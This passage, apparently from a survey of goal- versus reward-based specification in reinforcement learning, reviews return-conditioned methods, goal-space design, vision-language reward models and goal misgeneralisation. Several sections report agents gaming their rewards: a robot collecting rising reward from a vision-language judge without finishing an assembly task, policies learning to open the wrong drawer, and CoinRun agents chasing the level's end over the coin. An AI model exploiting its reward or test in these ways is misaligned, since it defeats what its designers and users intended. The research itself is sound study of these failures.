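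In a stochastic environment, an arbitrarily small change in the environment's probabilities can make the success rate change abruptly. This is a serious weakness for a robot whose simulator is only approximately right. The theory also assumes a finite environment, unlimited data and no approximation error, so it doesn't guarantee that a neural network will converge.

### Taking luck out of the label

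The label "10" is misleading because it depends on how the coin fell as well as on what the agent did. According to Štrupl and colleagues, Schmidhuber recognised the problem in his original paper and suggested using expected returns in random environments. Paster and colleagues turned that suggestion into a method called ESPER, which sorts trajectories into groups and relabels each trajectory with its group's average return. In the example, the runs that took the sure 6 form one group, labelled 6, and the runs that gambled form another, labelled 5. An agent asked for the highest label therefore takes the sure 6.

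The groups must reflect the agent's choices and not its luck. ESPER trains one network to assign the groups and an opposing network to predict the next state from them. The first network's training objective rewards groups that help predict the agent's actions and penalizes groups that help predict the next state. Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, imitation reliably achieves a requested outcome exactly when knowing that outcome reveals nothing extra about the environment's random events.

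They compared ESPER with the Decision Transformer and with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), another method based on dynamic programming. The scores below are the best average that each method reached, and 1 is the maximum:

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an unreliable opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| A simplified version of the puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

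The Connect Four comparison is uncertain because, according to the paper's text, the Decision Transformer's best average is no more than 0.2. In 2048, increasing the data twentyfold to five million frames didn't improve the Decision Transformer's performance. ESPER depends on learning a reasonable model of the environment, and training two networks against each other can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

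*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) points out that ESPER's policy mixes very different strategies if they have the same average return. The paper's method gives each trajectory a learned label z, which can describe the agent's future actions but must carry no information about randomness in the environment. Formally, z must have zero mutual information with the next reward and the next state, given the history and the current action. A second network V(z) learns the average return for each label. When the agent starts a task, the program samples many labels and picks the one with the highest predicted average, so the user no longer has to specify a desired return.

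In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the first action returns 100 with a probability of 1% and the second always returns 10. A policy asked for a return of 100 selects the first action, which returns 1 on average. If the labels can't record luck, the program compares the averages of 1 and 10 and selects the second action. Yang and colleagues prove that, with such labels, V(z) equals the return the policy gets, provided that the networks fit the data perfectly and the data match the environment.

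In practice, their method chose almost perfectly in a task like the one with the two keys. In a frozen-lake task where the agent often slips sideways, it did about as well as the Decision Transformer when the data was fairly good. When 70% of the recorded actions were random, their method still learned reasonable behaviour, while the Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain imitation.

### Joining pieces of different runs

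Suppose a household robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching the front door. Half of the recorded trips from the kitchen end in the pantry, and the other half go through the hall to the cellar. Other trips go from the bedroom through the hall to the front door. No trip goes from the kitchen to the front door, but the recordings contain both halves of that route.

Dynamic programming can join these trips, which researchers call *stitching*. The hall is worth 1 because the front door is the next stop, so going from the kitchen to the hall is also worth 1. A return-conditioned agent learns from labels on whole trips, and every trip from the kitchen earned 0. A request for 1 there matches no recording, and a request for 0 sends the robot to the pantry half the time and to the cellar the other half. Brandfonbrener and colleagues, whose example this follows, note that requesting 0 in the kitchen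 and then 1 in the hall would succeed half the time, but nobody would think to do that. Labels that account better for luck don't help, because this house has no randomness. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't solve stitching.

Memory can make the problem worse. In a simulated version where following the usual behaviour led to the junction, a network given only the current state did almost as well as dynamic programming. The Decision Transformer failed completely because its input included where each trip had started, and every recorded trip from that starting place had continued in the wrong direction. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues added misleading trips from the starting place, the network without memory failed too.

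*Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (Lei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the return with an estimate of an action's value. If half the recorded trips through the hall continued to the front door, going to the hall has a value of 0.5 and going to the pantry a value of 0. The paper's method, GCReinSL, trains the policy with these values as labels and trains the same model to predict the highest value available in each state. The prediction is trained with a squared error that gives weight m to guesses that are too low and 1 − m to guesses that are too high. If both actions are equally common, the kitchen's prediction is 0.25 with m at 0.5 and 0.45 with m at 0.9, and it approaches 0.5 as m approaches 1. The program then conditions the policy on the predicted value, and the robot goes to the hall.

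They tested a version for returns on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through mazes. The total adds the scores from six datasets, each out of about 100, and the middle columns show two of them:

| Method | Medium maze | Large maze | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 0.8 | 0.0 | 126.3 |
| GCReinSL | 49.0 | 38.2 | 316.4 |
| CQL | 80.5 | 34.8 | 371.2 |
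| IQL | 78.5 | 53.5 | 432.0 |

By these totals, Lei and colleagues' method closes about 78% of the Decision Transformer's gap to CQL and 62% of its gap to IQL, although they claim that it effectively closes the gap with dynamic programming. The totals also use the best scores rather than those at the end of training. Raising m sometimes lowered performance, possibly because the model then relied on values that were too high.

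The values describe the behaviour that produced the data, so the method improves on that behaviour only once, whereas full dynamic programming would keep improving. Averaging over what follows each action should also reduce the influence of luck, but these results don't test that because AntMaze's dynamics are deterministic.

### The reward and the number

Return conditioning can use any reward function, including ones for route, gentleness or yield that no goal state can express. But somebody still has to write that function, learn it from people's judgements or score the recordings by hand. One goal template also covers many tasks, whereas changing the requested return only asks for more or less of the same reward. An agent that lowers its requested return as it earns rewards must also keep receiving those rewards after training, like the other agents that use running totals.

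The user then has to choose what return to request. A farmer who requests 30 apples is asking the robot to imitate runs that yielded exactly 30, even if 50 would have been just as easy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried requests of 6,000, 9,000 and 12,000 for a simulated running robot and 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for AntMaze, and reported the best result for each. A user whose robot could do damage may not be able to try several requests before choosing one.

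The return a user should request also depends on the reward's scale. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best for an ordinary agent, but the user of a return-conditioned policy must double the request to get the same behavior. A reward learned from comparisons of equally long clips also has no fixed zero, because adding the same amount to every step leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. The user then has to look up what the recorded runs scored to know what "a gentleness of 10" means.

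## How the choice of goal space brings back the specification problem

A position such as (12, 9) is easier to interpret than a requested return of 10, because anyone can measure it on the table. But the position works as a goal only after a designer has decided which features of the state count, how to measure distance, how much error to allow, and whether one state may satisfy several goals. With different choices, unwanted behaviour can pass the goal test.

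### Four decisions about one block

FetchPush compares the block's position with the mark's, measures the straight-line distance between them and allows an error of up to 5 cm. Each row below changes one of these choices.

| Decision | Change to the pushing task | What now counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Features | φ leaves out the block's height | Pushing the block off the table beside a mark near the edge |
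| Distance | φ includes the block's angle, and the formula mixes centimetres with radians | Leaving the block facing backwards |
| Tolerance | 20 cm instead of 5 cm | Not touching the block |
| Goals per state | A block reaches a tray by touching it, so it can reach two trays at once | Leaving the block across the divider between two trays |

If the goal leaves out height, a block on the floor can count as a success even when every mark is on the table. Suppose a mark lies 2 cm from the table's edge, and the block falls off and comes to rest on the floor 2 cm beyond the edge. Its horizontal position is then 4 cm from the mark, which is close enough to pass.

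In the second row, the user wants the block to face a particular way. The designer adds its angle θ to φ and keeps the straight-line formula:

distance = √(Δx² + Δy² + Δθ²)

With positions in metres and a tolerance of 0.05, the angle can be wrong by at most 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. With positions in centimetres and a tolerance of 5, a block within 3.9 cm of the mark can face in any direction, because the largest possible angle error, half a turn, is only 3.14 radians. The choice of units therefore changes how much the angle matters. A goal with several features contains weights, much as a reward with several terms does, but the weights in a goal are easier to overlook.

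Straight-line distance also ignores obstacles, so a block on the wrong side of a thin partition can pass the goal test. In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) describe a goal by its *temporal distances*, which in a deterministic world are the numbers of steps the best policy needs to reach it from every other state. If the goal test used temporal distance, the wrong side of the partition would be far from the goal. But a stove that is on would be close to the same stove turned off, because one button press separates the two states.

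The third row uses the tolerance that Andrychowicz and colleagues allowed for sliding a puck. For a push from (0, 0) to (20, 0), this tolerance is so large that the block meets the goal before the arm moves. With a very small tolerance, the arm keeps nudging a block that any user would have left alone. No single tolerance suits every task, and Salt and Gallagher use 0.001 for a motor's speed but 0.45 for a position in a maze.

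The last row concerns overlapping goals. Standard hindsight relabelling assumes one goal per state, and Matthews and colleagues point out that this doesn't suit everyday goals such as washing up or folding the laundry. In the tray example, overlap lets the arm succeed without using its goal as input, by always putting the block on the divider, where it touches both trays. Allowing only one goal per state prevents this, but it also rules out useful goals such as "in either tray", and someone still has to decide which tray a block on the divider belongs to.

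### Specifying too little and too much

Rani and colleagues call an objective *underspecified* if traces other than the intended one (the target) are also optimal. The opposite mistake is an *overspecified* objective, for which the target is the only optimal trace but a smaller objective would also have singled it out. A goal's size is the number of facts it lists, and a reward function's size is the number of non-zero scores it gives to pairs of facts and actions.

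Suppose a robot has to carry a suitcase to a desk, and there is only one shortest way to do it. The goal "the suitcase is on the desk" is enough. Adding "the robot's hand is empty" overspecifies the goal, because the robot has to let go of the suitcase anyway. The extra fact does no harm, since both goals have the same single best trace. It would matter if the robot were also carrying a second bag that it had no reason to put down.

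The definition of underspecification is strict. If the robot can pass a chair on either side in the same number of steps, the goal is underspecified even if nobody cares which side it chooses. The faults in the table above are more serious because the user would reject the extra solutions.

In ordinary speech, a goal is also overspecified if it makes a task impossible, for example by requiring everything in a living room to be put back exactly as it was. Under these definitions, such a goal is incorrect because the target behaviour doesn't achieve it.

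### What people chose when asked for a goal

Rani and colleagues tested whether people specify goals more accurately than rewards. Fifteen people, ten of whom had never taken an AI course, watched videos of three tasks: a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car charging its battery and delivering a passenger. For each video, they had to specify a goal and a reward function that would produce the behaviour.

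They specified a goal by choosing which of six or seven facts the robot had to achieve, and a reward by filling in a grid with a score for each combination of fact and action. A program then computed the best behaviour under those scores and compared it with the video.

| Study | Participants | Specifications of each kind | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 45 | 18% | 47% |
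| Videos that also showed facts becoming false | 5 | 15 | 73% | 67% |
| Suitcase task only, with scores for facts alone | 15 | 15 | 67% | 67% |

The most common mistake was to include facts that were true only partway through the task. For example, someone who had watched the robot pick up the suitcase, carry it and put it down might include "the robot is holding the suitcase" in the goal. No plan can achieve that goal, because the robot can't hold the suitcase and have put it down at the same time. These participants were describing a procedure, which a reward function can accommodate by giving points for intermediate steps. According to the paper's text, 75% of participants with incorrect goals added wrong facts and very few left facts out, but its results table labels all the incorrect goals as incomplete.

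The first follow-up study supports this explanation. Once the videos showed which facts had become false, most goals were correct. But only five people took part, and the difference between 73% and 67% is one specification.

The scoring favoured rewards somewhat. An incomplete goal counted as incorrect, whereas a reward function that allowed several optimal behaviours counted as correct if one of them was the target. Excluding those reward functions lowers the main study's figure for rewards from 47% to 38%, still about twice the figure for goals.

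People nevertheless preferred goals. In the main study, 87% found them easier to specify and 73% found them more intuitive. Participants took an average of 82 seconds to specify a goal and 149 to specify a reward function, and they rated the mental demand at 9.4 out of 20 for goals and 12.7 for rewards. Another fifteen people picked which of three videos matched a given objective. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards, so they understood both about equally well.

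Rani and colleagues call their findings "preliminary". The tasks were deterministic, and each had few enough facts for a person to consider them all. The researchers also wrote the list of facts, so participants never had to think of a feature, choose a distance or set a tolerance. The study shows that people can make mistakes even when choosing from a short list, but it can't show how often they would make them when designing a whole goal space.

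### When the goal is a picture

A user can supply a photograph of the finished table instead of listing features, but if φ returns the whole camera image, every pixel becomes a feature.

Suppose the goal is a 64 × 64 image of a white table with a black block covering 36 pixels, and each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 1. If the block doesn't overlap its goal position, the squared difference between the current image and the goal image is 72, whether the block is just beside the target or at the far end of the table. If the block is in exactly the right place but evening light makes the table darker by 0.15, the squared difference is about 91, which is larger than the error for a misplaced block. If the goal image also shows the robot's arm, which covers far more pixels than the block, the robot can remove most of the difference by matching the arm's pose.

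Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius (2020), in *Self-Supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-Centric Representations*, note that distances between raw images correspond poorly to distances between the scenes they show. Irrelevant pixels also make it harder to learn from images. *MInCo* (2025) reports results on a task in which a simulated figure must stand up. Dreamer, a widely used algorithm, scored 959 with the standard background and 493 with a moving one. *MInCo*'s method scored 964 with the moving background, so the images still contained the information needed for the task. These images showed the current state rather than a goal, but goal photographs contain the same kind of clutter.

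Extra objects can also lower a policy's success rate. *What Matters, When?* (2026) tested robot policies that had learned by imitation to pick up and place an object. With other objects in view, success fell to 39.5% on one task and 14.0% on another. On a physical arm, the standard policy failed every trial in these conditions. A version that also received a cropped picture of the object relevant to each stage succeeded in 13 of 20 trials on one task and 12 of 20 on the other.

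*Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further and represents the goal as a *mask*, an image that marks only the pixels belonging to the target object. The mask removes lighting and clutter from the goal, but somebody has to tell the object detector what to look for, which is again a choice of features.

### When the goal is an embedding

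An encoder is a neural network that compresses a state or an image into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Like the latent states that safety filters use, an embedding can lose details that matter. Suppose it doesn't record which side of a block faces up, and users request each of two sides equally often. The policy then receives the same embedding for both requests, so it succeeds at most half the time. If the goal test uses the same embedding, measured success can reach 100% even though half the blocks are the wrong way up.

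An encoder may drop a feature because of how it learns. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) discusses a task in which a simulated arm reaches for a randomly placed target. It hypothesizes, but has not confirmed by measurement, that the embedding under-represents the target's position because the arm's actions don't affect it, even though that position determines the reward.

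Scenes with several objects are also difficult because, as Zadaianchuk and colleagues point out, the objects' descriptions can overlap when one vector describes the whole scene. Their method gives each object a separate description, including its position and appearance, and works through the objects in a goal image one at a time. This makes goals easier to learn, partly because people decided in advance what an object's description should contain.

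Park and colleagues prove that temporal distances retain enough information for an optimal policy and discard noise in the images. The proof assumes that each image comes from an underlying state and treats any difference between images of the same state as noise, so a person still has to decide whether a scratch on a block is part of the block's state. In practice, their method learns an embedding from which a network can estimate these distances. Across 13 tasks without images, this raised average success from 34% to 41%.

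However, the embedding failed on two puzzles with image goals. Each puzzle is a grid of buttons, and pressing one changes the colour of that button and its neighbours. Agents given the raw goal image succeeded 22% of the time on the smaller puzzle and 65% on the larger one, but agents given any of the five learned embeddings scored 0 on both.

Park and colleagues attribute this to when the network combines the current and goal images. With a raw goal image, it can compare their colours button by button from the start, whereas an embedding summarises the goal separately from the current image. The network also scored 0 when they made it process raw goal images separately. This supports their explanation but doesn't show whether the summary had lost the colours or kept them in a form the policy couldn't use.

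Better goal embeddings don't always help. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated exact temporal distances in simulated mazes and then corrupted them. The strongest corruption roughly reversed the ranking of distant goals, but success fell by only 5 or 6 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Adding a richer encoding of the agent's position raised one algorithm's success rate from 32% to 84%.

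These results don't show that the choice of φ is unimportant. Sakib and colleagues corrupted the description the policy received, not the test for reaching the goal. The corruption also stayed fixed throughout training, so each location could keep a distinct, recognisable description, even if the distances in it were misleading. If an encoder instead gives two different goals the same description, no policy can distinguish them.

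### When the goal is a sentence

There is no obvious way to measure the distance between the state of a kitchen and the sentence "open the middle drawer". Liu and colleagues, whose agent generated its own goals, noted this difficulty for text and image goals. Researchers now often use a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text, to score how well a robot has followed an instruction. The score replaces both φ and the distance, and often the tolerance too.

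Such models can make basic mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) describes two by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics. It gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was meant to place a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel, and 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that paraphrasing an instruction can also produce contradictory rewards for the same recording.

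A designer can make a model stricter by raising its threshold for success. *VLAW* (2026) found that a model asked for a yes or no answer said yes too readily, so the paper counted a run as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This reduced the number of false successes in a sample of 40 runs. The threshold works like the tolerance for the block, except that it applies to a probability the model assigns rather than a physical distance.

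Training can make a reward model's occasional mistakes much more common. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a simulated robot learned to collect more and more reward from a vision-language model for an assembly task that it never completed. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour when GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro supplied the reward. Robots learned 24 of 40 tasks with the paper's own model, which was trained specifically to judge progress from video, and fewer than 10 with the strong general models used for comparison. Better judges clearly help, but the robots still failed to learn the other 16 tasks.

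*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) measured a less obvious failure. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and a reward model called Robometer scored each attempt from eight camera frames. The paper compared training on these scores with training on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened.

| Training reward | Opened the middle drawer | Failed, but opened the upper drawer further |
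|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17% | 14% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% |
| Simulator's record | 31% | 16% |

Training with the Robometer reward model made the robot better at the task but also much more likely to open the wrong drawer. The same happened with a second reward model. On a physical robot, the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer rose from 8% to 24% after Robometer training, but only to 10% after training on the simulator's record.

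Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a standard result for training that penalises a policy for moving too far from where it started. In the ideal case,

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × exp(score / β)

where a smaller β allows a larger change. Suppose the right drawer scores 0.8, the wrong drawer 0.75 and other failures 0.2, and β is 0.5. If the initial shares are 17%, 14% and 69%, the new ones are about 34%, 25% and 41%. The wrong drawer becomes more common even though the right one has a higher score, because both displace failures that score much lower.

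The remedy is to re-render the frames with every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original place, and to score those frames instead. With this reward, the robot opened the middle drawer in 31% of attempts and the wrong one in 16%, about the same as with the simulator's record. But because the re-rendered frames hide any change to the other objects, the reward presumably can't penalise the robot for moving one of them or for breaking a vase.

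### Whether looking at examples is enough

Choosing features may still be easier than weighting reward terms. A designer who balances five terms has to decide how many centimetres of error to trade for a given amount of force, and cannot judge from any single scene whether the balance is right. A goal test gives a yes or no for each state, so a person can look at a hundred final states and correct φ wherever the test is wrong.

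The user study supports part of this argument. People specified goals faster and with less effort than rewards, and their accuracy rose sharply once the videos showed which facts had become false, but they weren't reliably more accurate with goals than with rewards. The chosen features also still need weights, as the mixture of centimetres and radians showed.

Looking at examples also works only if they include the mistake. If an untrained arm pushes the block off the table in 1% of episodes, a random sample of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of including no such case. If the goal test accepts a block on the floor, training may make this rare accident common.

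In the drawer task, the mistake was already frequent before training, but the usual summary of Robometer's accuracy hid it. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but it outscored an attempt that had opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time. The overall figure was higher because most failures had achieved very little and were easy to score below successes. The robot's rising success rate didn't reveal the problem either.

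Luo and colleagues propose a better check, which uses only attempts made before training. It sorts them by outcome and compares the average score of each kind of failure with the scores of the outcomes that failure could replace. Its predictions were right in all nine studies where they used it. In one, the robot had to stack a particular cube with a decoy beside it, and they predicted which of three arrangements would cause trouble. After training, the robot stacked the decoy in 69% of attempts in that arrangement, up from 20%, and the share didn't rise in the other two.

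This is good evidence that examples can expose a faulty goal test before training makes the fault worse. But Luo and colleagues already knew to count wrong drawers and wrong cubes separately, and the simulator recorded both. A designer who hasn't thought of a failure can't sort the examples by it. Inspecting the highest-scoring attempts should reveal more than a random sample would, provided the person looking can see what went wrong.

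## Whether goals carry over to changed environments better than rewards

Examples can expose a faulty goal test only if they resemble the situations the agent will meet. A robot trained on one table may later work on a rougher table, in a rearranged room or with a different arm. "The block is on the mark" means the same in all these cases, which is a good reason to expect goals to carry over better than rewards.

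### What survives a change of physics

Suppose a push of 2 newtons slides the block 20 cm to the mark on a bare table but only 10 cm on a rubber mat. A designer who found that force by trial and error might reward the arm for using it. On the mat, the arm would earn this reward for a push that leaves the block halfway to the mark, but it would pass the goal test only with a push that gets the block there.

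Rewards for progress can fail too. Suppose a partition is added between the block and the mark, and the block starts against it, 8 cm from the mark. Moving the block round the partition takes 30 steps, during which it is 20 cm from the mark on average. In a 50-step episode with no discount, a penalty equal to the distance at each step adds up to 600 for going round and 400 for leaving the block alone, so the best policy is to do nothing. A reward of 1 for each step at the mark gives 20 for going round and 0 for doing nothing. Without the partition, the best policy under either reward is to move the block straight to the mark.

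*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves a theorem that supports part of this argument. The paper calls a reward inferred from demonstrations *disentangled* if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward however the environment responds to actions. The theorem shows that a reward can be disentangled for every possible environment only if it depends on nothing but the state. A goal test meets this requirement, unlike the 2-newton reward. But a reward of 1 for state B and 0.2 for state C also meets it, so the theorem supports choosing rewards on states over rewards on actions, not goals over rewards. The distance penalty also depends only on the state, and it still failed because of the partition.

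Learned rewards can also be made more portable. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a condition on the training environment under which a learned reward on states transfers to all other environments. In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) let the reward depend on actions, but compute it from a representation with as little information as possible about the training physics. In four simulated control tasks with changed physics, their rewards led to higher returns than those of competing methods.

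A goal keeps its meaning only while φ measures the same thing. If φ reads the block's position from a camera and somebody moves the camera, the coordinates (20, 0) refer to a different spot on the table.

### Lava on the way to the gold

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a pot of gold quickly and keep off the grass. She has only grass and dirt in mind when she writes the reward. The robot later comes to a patch of lava, which her reward doesn't penalise, and drives into it.

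A goal state has the same defect. If the lava only damages the robot, the goal "at the gold" still favours the quicker route across it, even when the robot knows exactly what will happen, as with the vase on the way to the door. If the lava would destroy the robot, that route would not reach the gold, but a robot that had never encountered lava wouldn't know this. An agent that accepts avoid-regions at test time can go around the lava, provided somebody has noticed it.

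Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants. They assume that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V)

where V is the value, under the true reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β reflects how good a designer Alice is. There was no lava in training, so a true reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it give the same V. The robot therefore can't tell which of them Alice meant.

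What the robot does with this uncertainty matters. Suppose each step costs 1, and crossing the lava adds −5, 0 or 5, with equal probability:

| Route | Average total | Worst total |
|---|---|---|
| Across the lava, 8 steps | −8 | −13 |
| Round it, 12 steps | −12 | −12 |

A robot that maximises average reward still crosses the lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it plan for the worst case. They tested this on maps that were 5% lava, although the training map had none. The cautious robot avoided lava much better than one that maximised the written reward, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw numbers for each square. It did less well when the written reward relied on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target. Its caution also makes it avoid unfamiliar things that would have been good.

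The same reasoning should work for goals. Where there is no lava, "at the gold" and "at the gold, without having touched lava" lead to the same behaviour, so a robot could treat the first as evidence for the second.

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, allow that a stated goal may be incomplete. They call it misaligned if some plan achieves it without achieving what the user wanted. In their example, a user asks for tea, and the robot makes it with the nearest leaves, which are poor. The user had imagined the robot climbing a ladder to fetch better ones, but this robot can't climb. If the user describes that plan, the robot can simulate it in the world as the user pictures it. The simulated final state contains everything the user wanted, along with incidental facts such as where the ladder stands, and the robot has to separate the two with as few questions as possible.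 Asking "is that all?" isn't enough, because people don't think to mention what they take for granted, such as making the tea with water.

*Expectation Alignment* (2024) describes the same mismatch for reward functions, so replacing rewards with goals doesn't remove it. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), language models questioned users whose goals rested on false beliefs about a robot, and in some domains this made the models much better at identifying the true goal.

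### Telling three failures apart

Lava is a case where the specification itself is wrong in the new environment. Two other failures can occur when the specification is right:

| Failure | Change to the table | What the arm does | Result of the goal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specification is wrong | Someone varnishes the direct route | Pushes the block through the varnish | Success |
| The goal is out of reach | A partition seals off the mark | Nothing it tries can work | Failure under every policy |
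| The policy pursues something else | The mark moves | Pushes the block to the old place | Failure, though another policy would succeed |

A falling success rate can reveal the second and third failures but not the first. More than one failure can happen at once. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a goal can be specified wrongly and also learned wrongly.

### When the goal is out of reach

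If the partition seals off the mark completely, every policy scores zero on the all-or-nothing test, as with the farmer's target of 100 apples. The distance penalty, though misleading when the partition was partial, still ranks a block 8 cm away above one 40 cm away. So whether an all-or-nothing test is safer depends on whether the change blocks one route or all of them.

An agent can try to recognise goals it can't reach. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose their own intermediate targets and adds an estimator that rejects the unreachable ones. But the estimator has to predict what the agent can do in the new environment, so it may fail there for the same reasons the agent does.

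The opposite mistake is to treat a reachable goal as unreachable. In *Dueling World Models* (2026), an agent planned routes through a grid of four rooms by imagining the results of its actions. Training episodes ended on contact with the goal, so none of the 200,000 recorded transitions started there. The agent's model placed the goal square 10.5 cells from its true position, but its error elsewhere was about 0.005 cells. No imagined plan ended at the goal, and the agent's success rate was zero, although its predictions scored perfectly on the usual measures. Letting the data-gathering agent walk through the goal square raised the success rate to 100%.

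### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example of a policy that pursues something other than what it was rewarded for comes from the video game CoinRun, where an agent dodges obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

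Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, and distinguish it from a *capability* failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. They use "goal" for whatever the agent's behaviour appears to aim at. But the CoinRun reward was also a goal test in the narrower sense, since the agent received it only for touching the coin. This test was correct in every level, old and new, so stating the task as a goal didn't prevent the failure.

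It is hard to predict what an agent will learn instead. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Yet its critic assigned the highest value to standing just in front of the wall. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces that preference to an arbitrary choice of colour channel.

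In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach one kind of object in a maze, or first one kind and then another, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs, even though the agents had never faced a choice during training. Agents trained in two stages also kept preferences from the first stage after the second. Retraining an agent on a new goal may therefore leave the old one active in unfamiliar surroundings.

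More varied training helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents learned to find coins anywhere when the coins were scattered over the rightmost 20% of each training level.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show why including a few levels where a substitute goal fails may not be enough to teach an agent the right goal. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the substitute fails in a fraction α of levels, pursuing it lowers the average score by at most α. Training that stops within ε of the best average score can therefore produce an agent that pursues the substitute whenever α is no more than ε. In two of their three grid games, the agent learned the right goal only when about 10% of training levels distinguished it from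 the substitute, while in the third, 1% was enough.

Their alternative concentrates training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In theory, this keeps the average shortfall within ε for any mix of levels. The most advanced version, which knew the best possible scores, worked even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals. When the method had to estimate those scores from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests. It also needs a reward that is correct in the rare levels, so it can correct an agent that runs past a coin but can't make up for Alice's failure to penalise lava.

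### Whether training on many goals helps

A goal-conditioned agent should be less prone to this failure. If each episode's goal is drawn uniformly at random from 100 squares, a policy that always runs to the same square succeeds only 1% of the time, so training strongly favors policies that use the goal input. Brown and Young's results don't test this, because their agents had no goal input and the second goal replaced the first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention a 2023 project by Starace that gave agents task descriptions in language for this purpose.

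Most of the recent evidence comes from robot policies that follow written instructions in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The evidence is indirect because these policies mainly imitate demonstrations. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". The policy π₀ still completed 43.4% of the tasks in LIBERO-Object, apparently by inferring the task from the scene. It completed only 2.2% in LIBERO-Goal, where different tasks share the same scene. These results support the argument for many goals, as long as the goals occur in the same surroundings.

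However, a policy can depend on an instruction without following it. When *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, the policies it tested nearly always carried out the original task. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) argues that an instruction can become a shortcut that overrides what the robot sees. Its test moves the bowl, the cream cheese and the wine bottle to new positions and leaves their old places empty. A policy that had learned "bowl" as the name of a place would reach for the empty spot. This is the same mistake as in CoinRun, except that the policy learns a separate location for each instruction. Adding instructions doesn't prevent it if each object stays in the same place throughout training.

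*RageVLA* (2026) also randomizes the position of every object, and it moves tasks to other scenes and paraphrases the instructions. As objects moved further from their usual places, its policy's performance declined much more slowly than a standard policy's. But the policy also receives the objects' positions as an input, so the random placement may not fully explain this.

A robot that fails when the layout changes may still be pursuing the right goal. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) succeeded 67.3% of the time in altered layouts, 21.3 percentage points below its usual rate, even though a separate component always marked the target correctly. The paper attributes the drop to arm movements that didn't adapt to the new positions, which is a capability failure.

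Testing an agent on new goals is different from testing it in new surroundings, and new goals can be easier than they look. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that an agent trained on the black squares of a chessboard can reach the white ones by interpolation, so the paper's agents train on goals near the centre and are tested on goals near the edge. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines whether agents trained on nearby goals can reach distant ones. The goal's format also matters. In *Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection* (2025), one format is a list of eight numbers, one for each object, but training uses only five of the objects. The agent cannot learn what the other three numbers mean, whereas a mask can mark a new object.

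### The missing comparison

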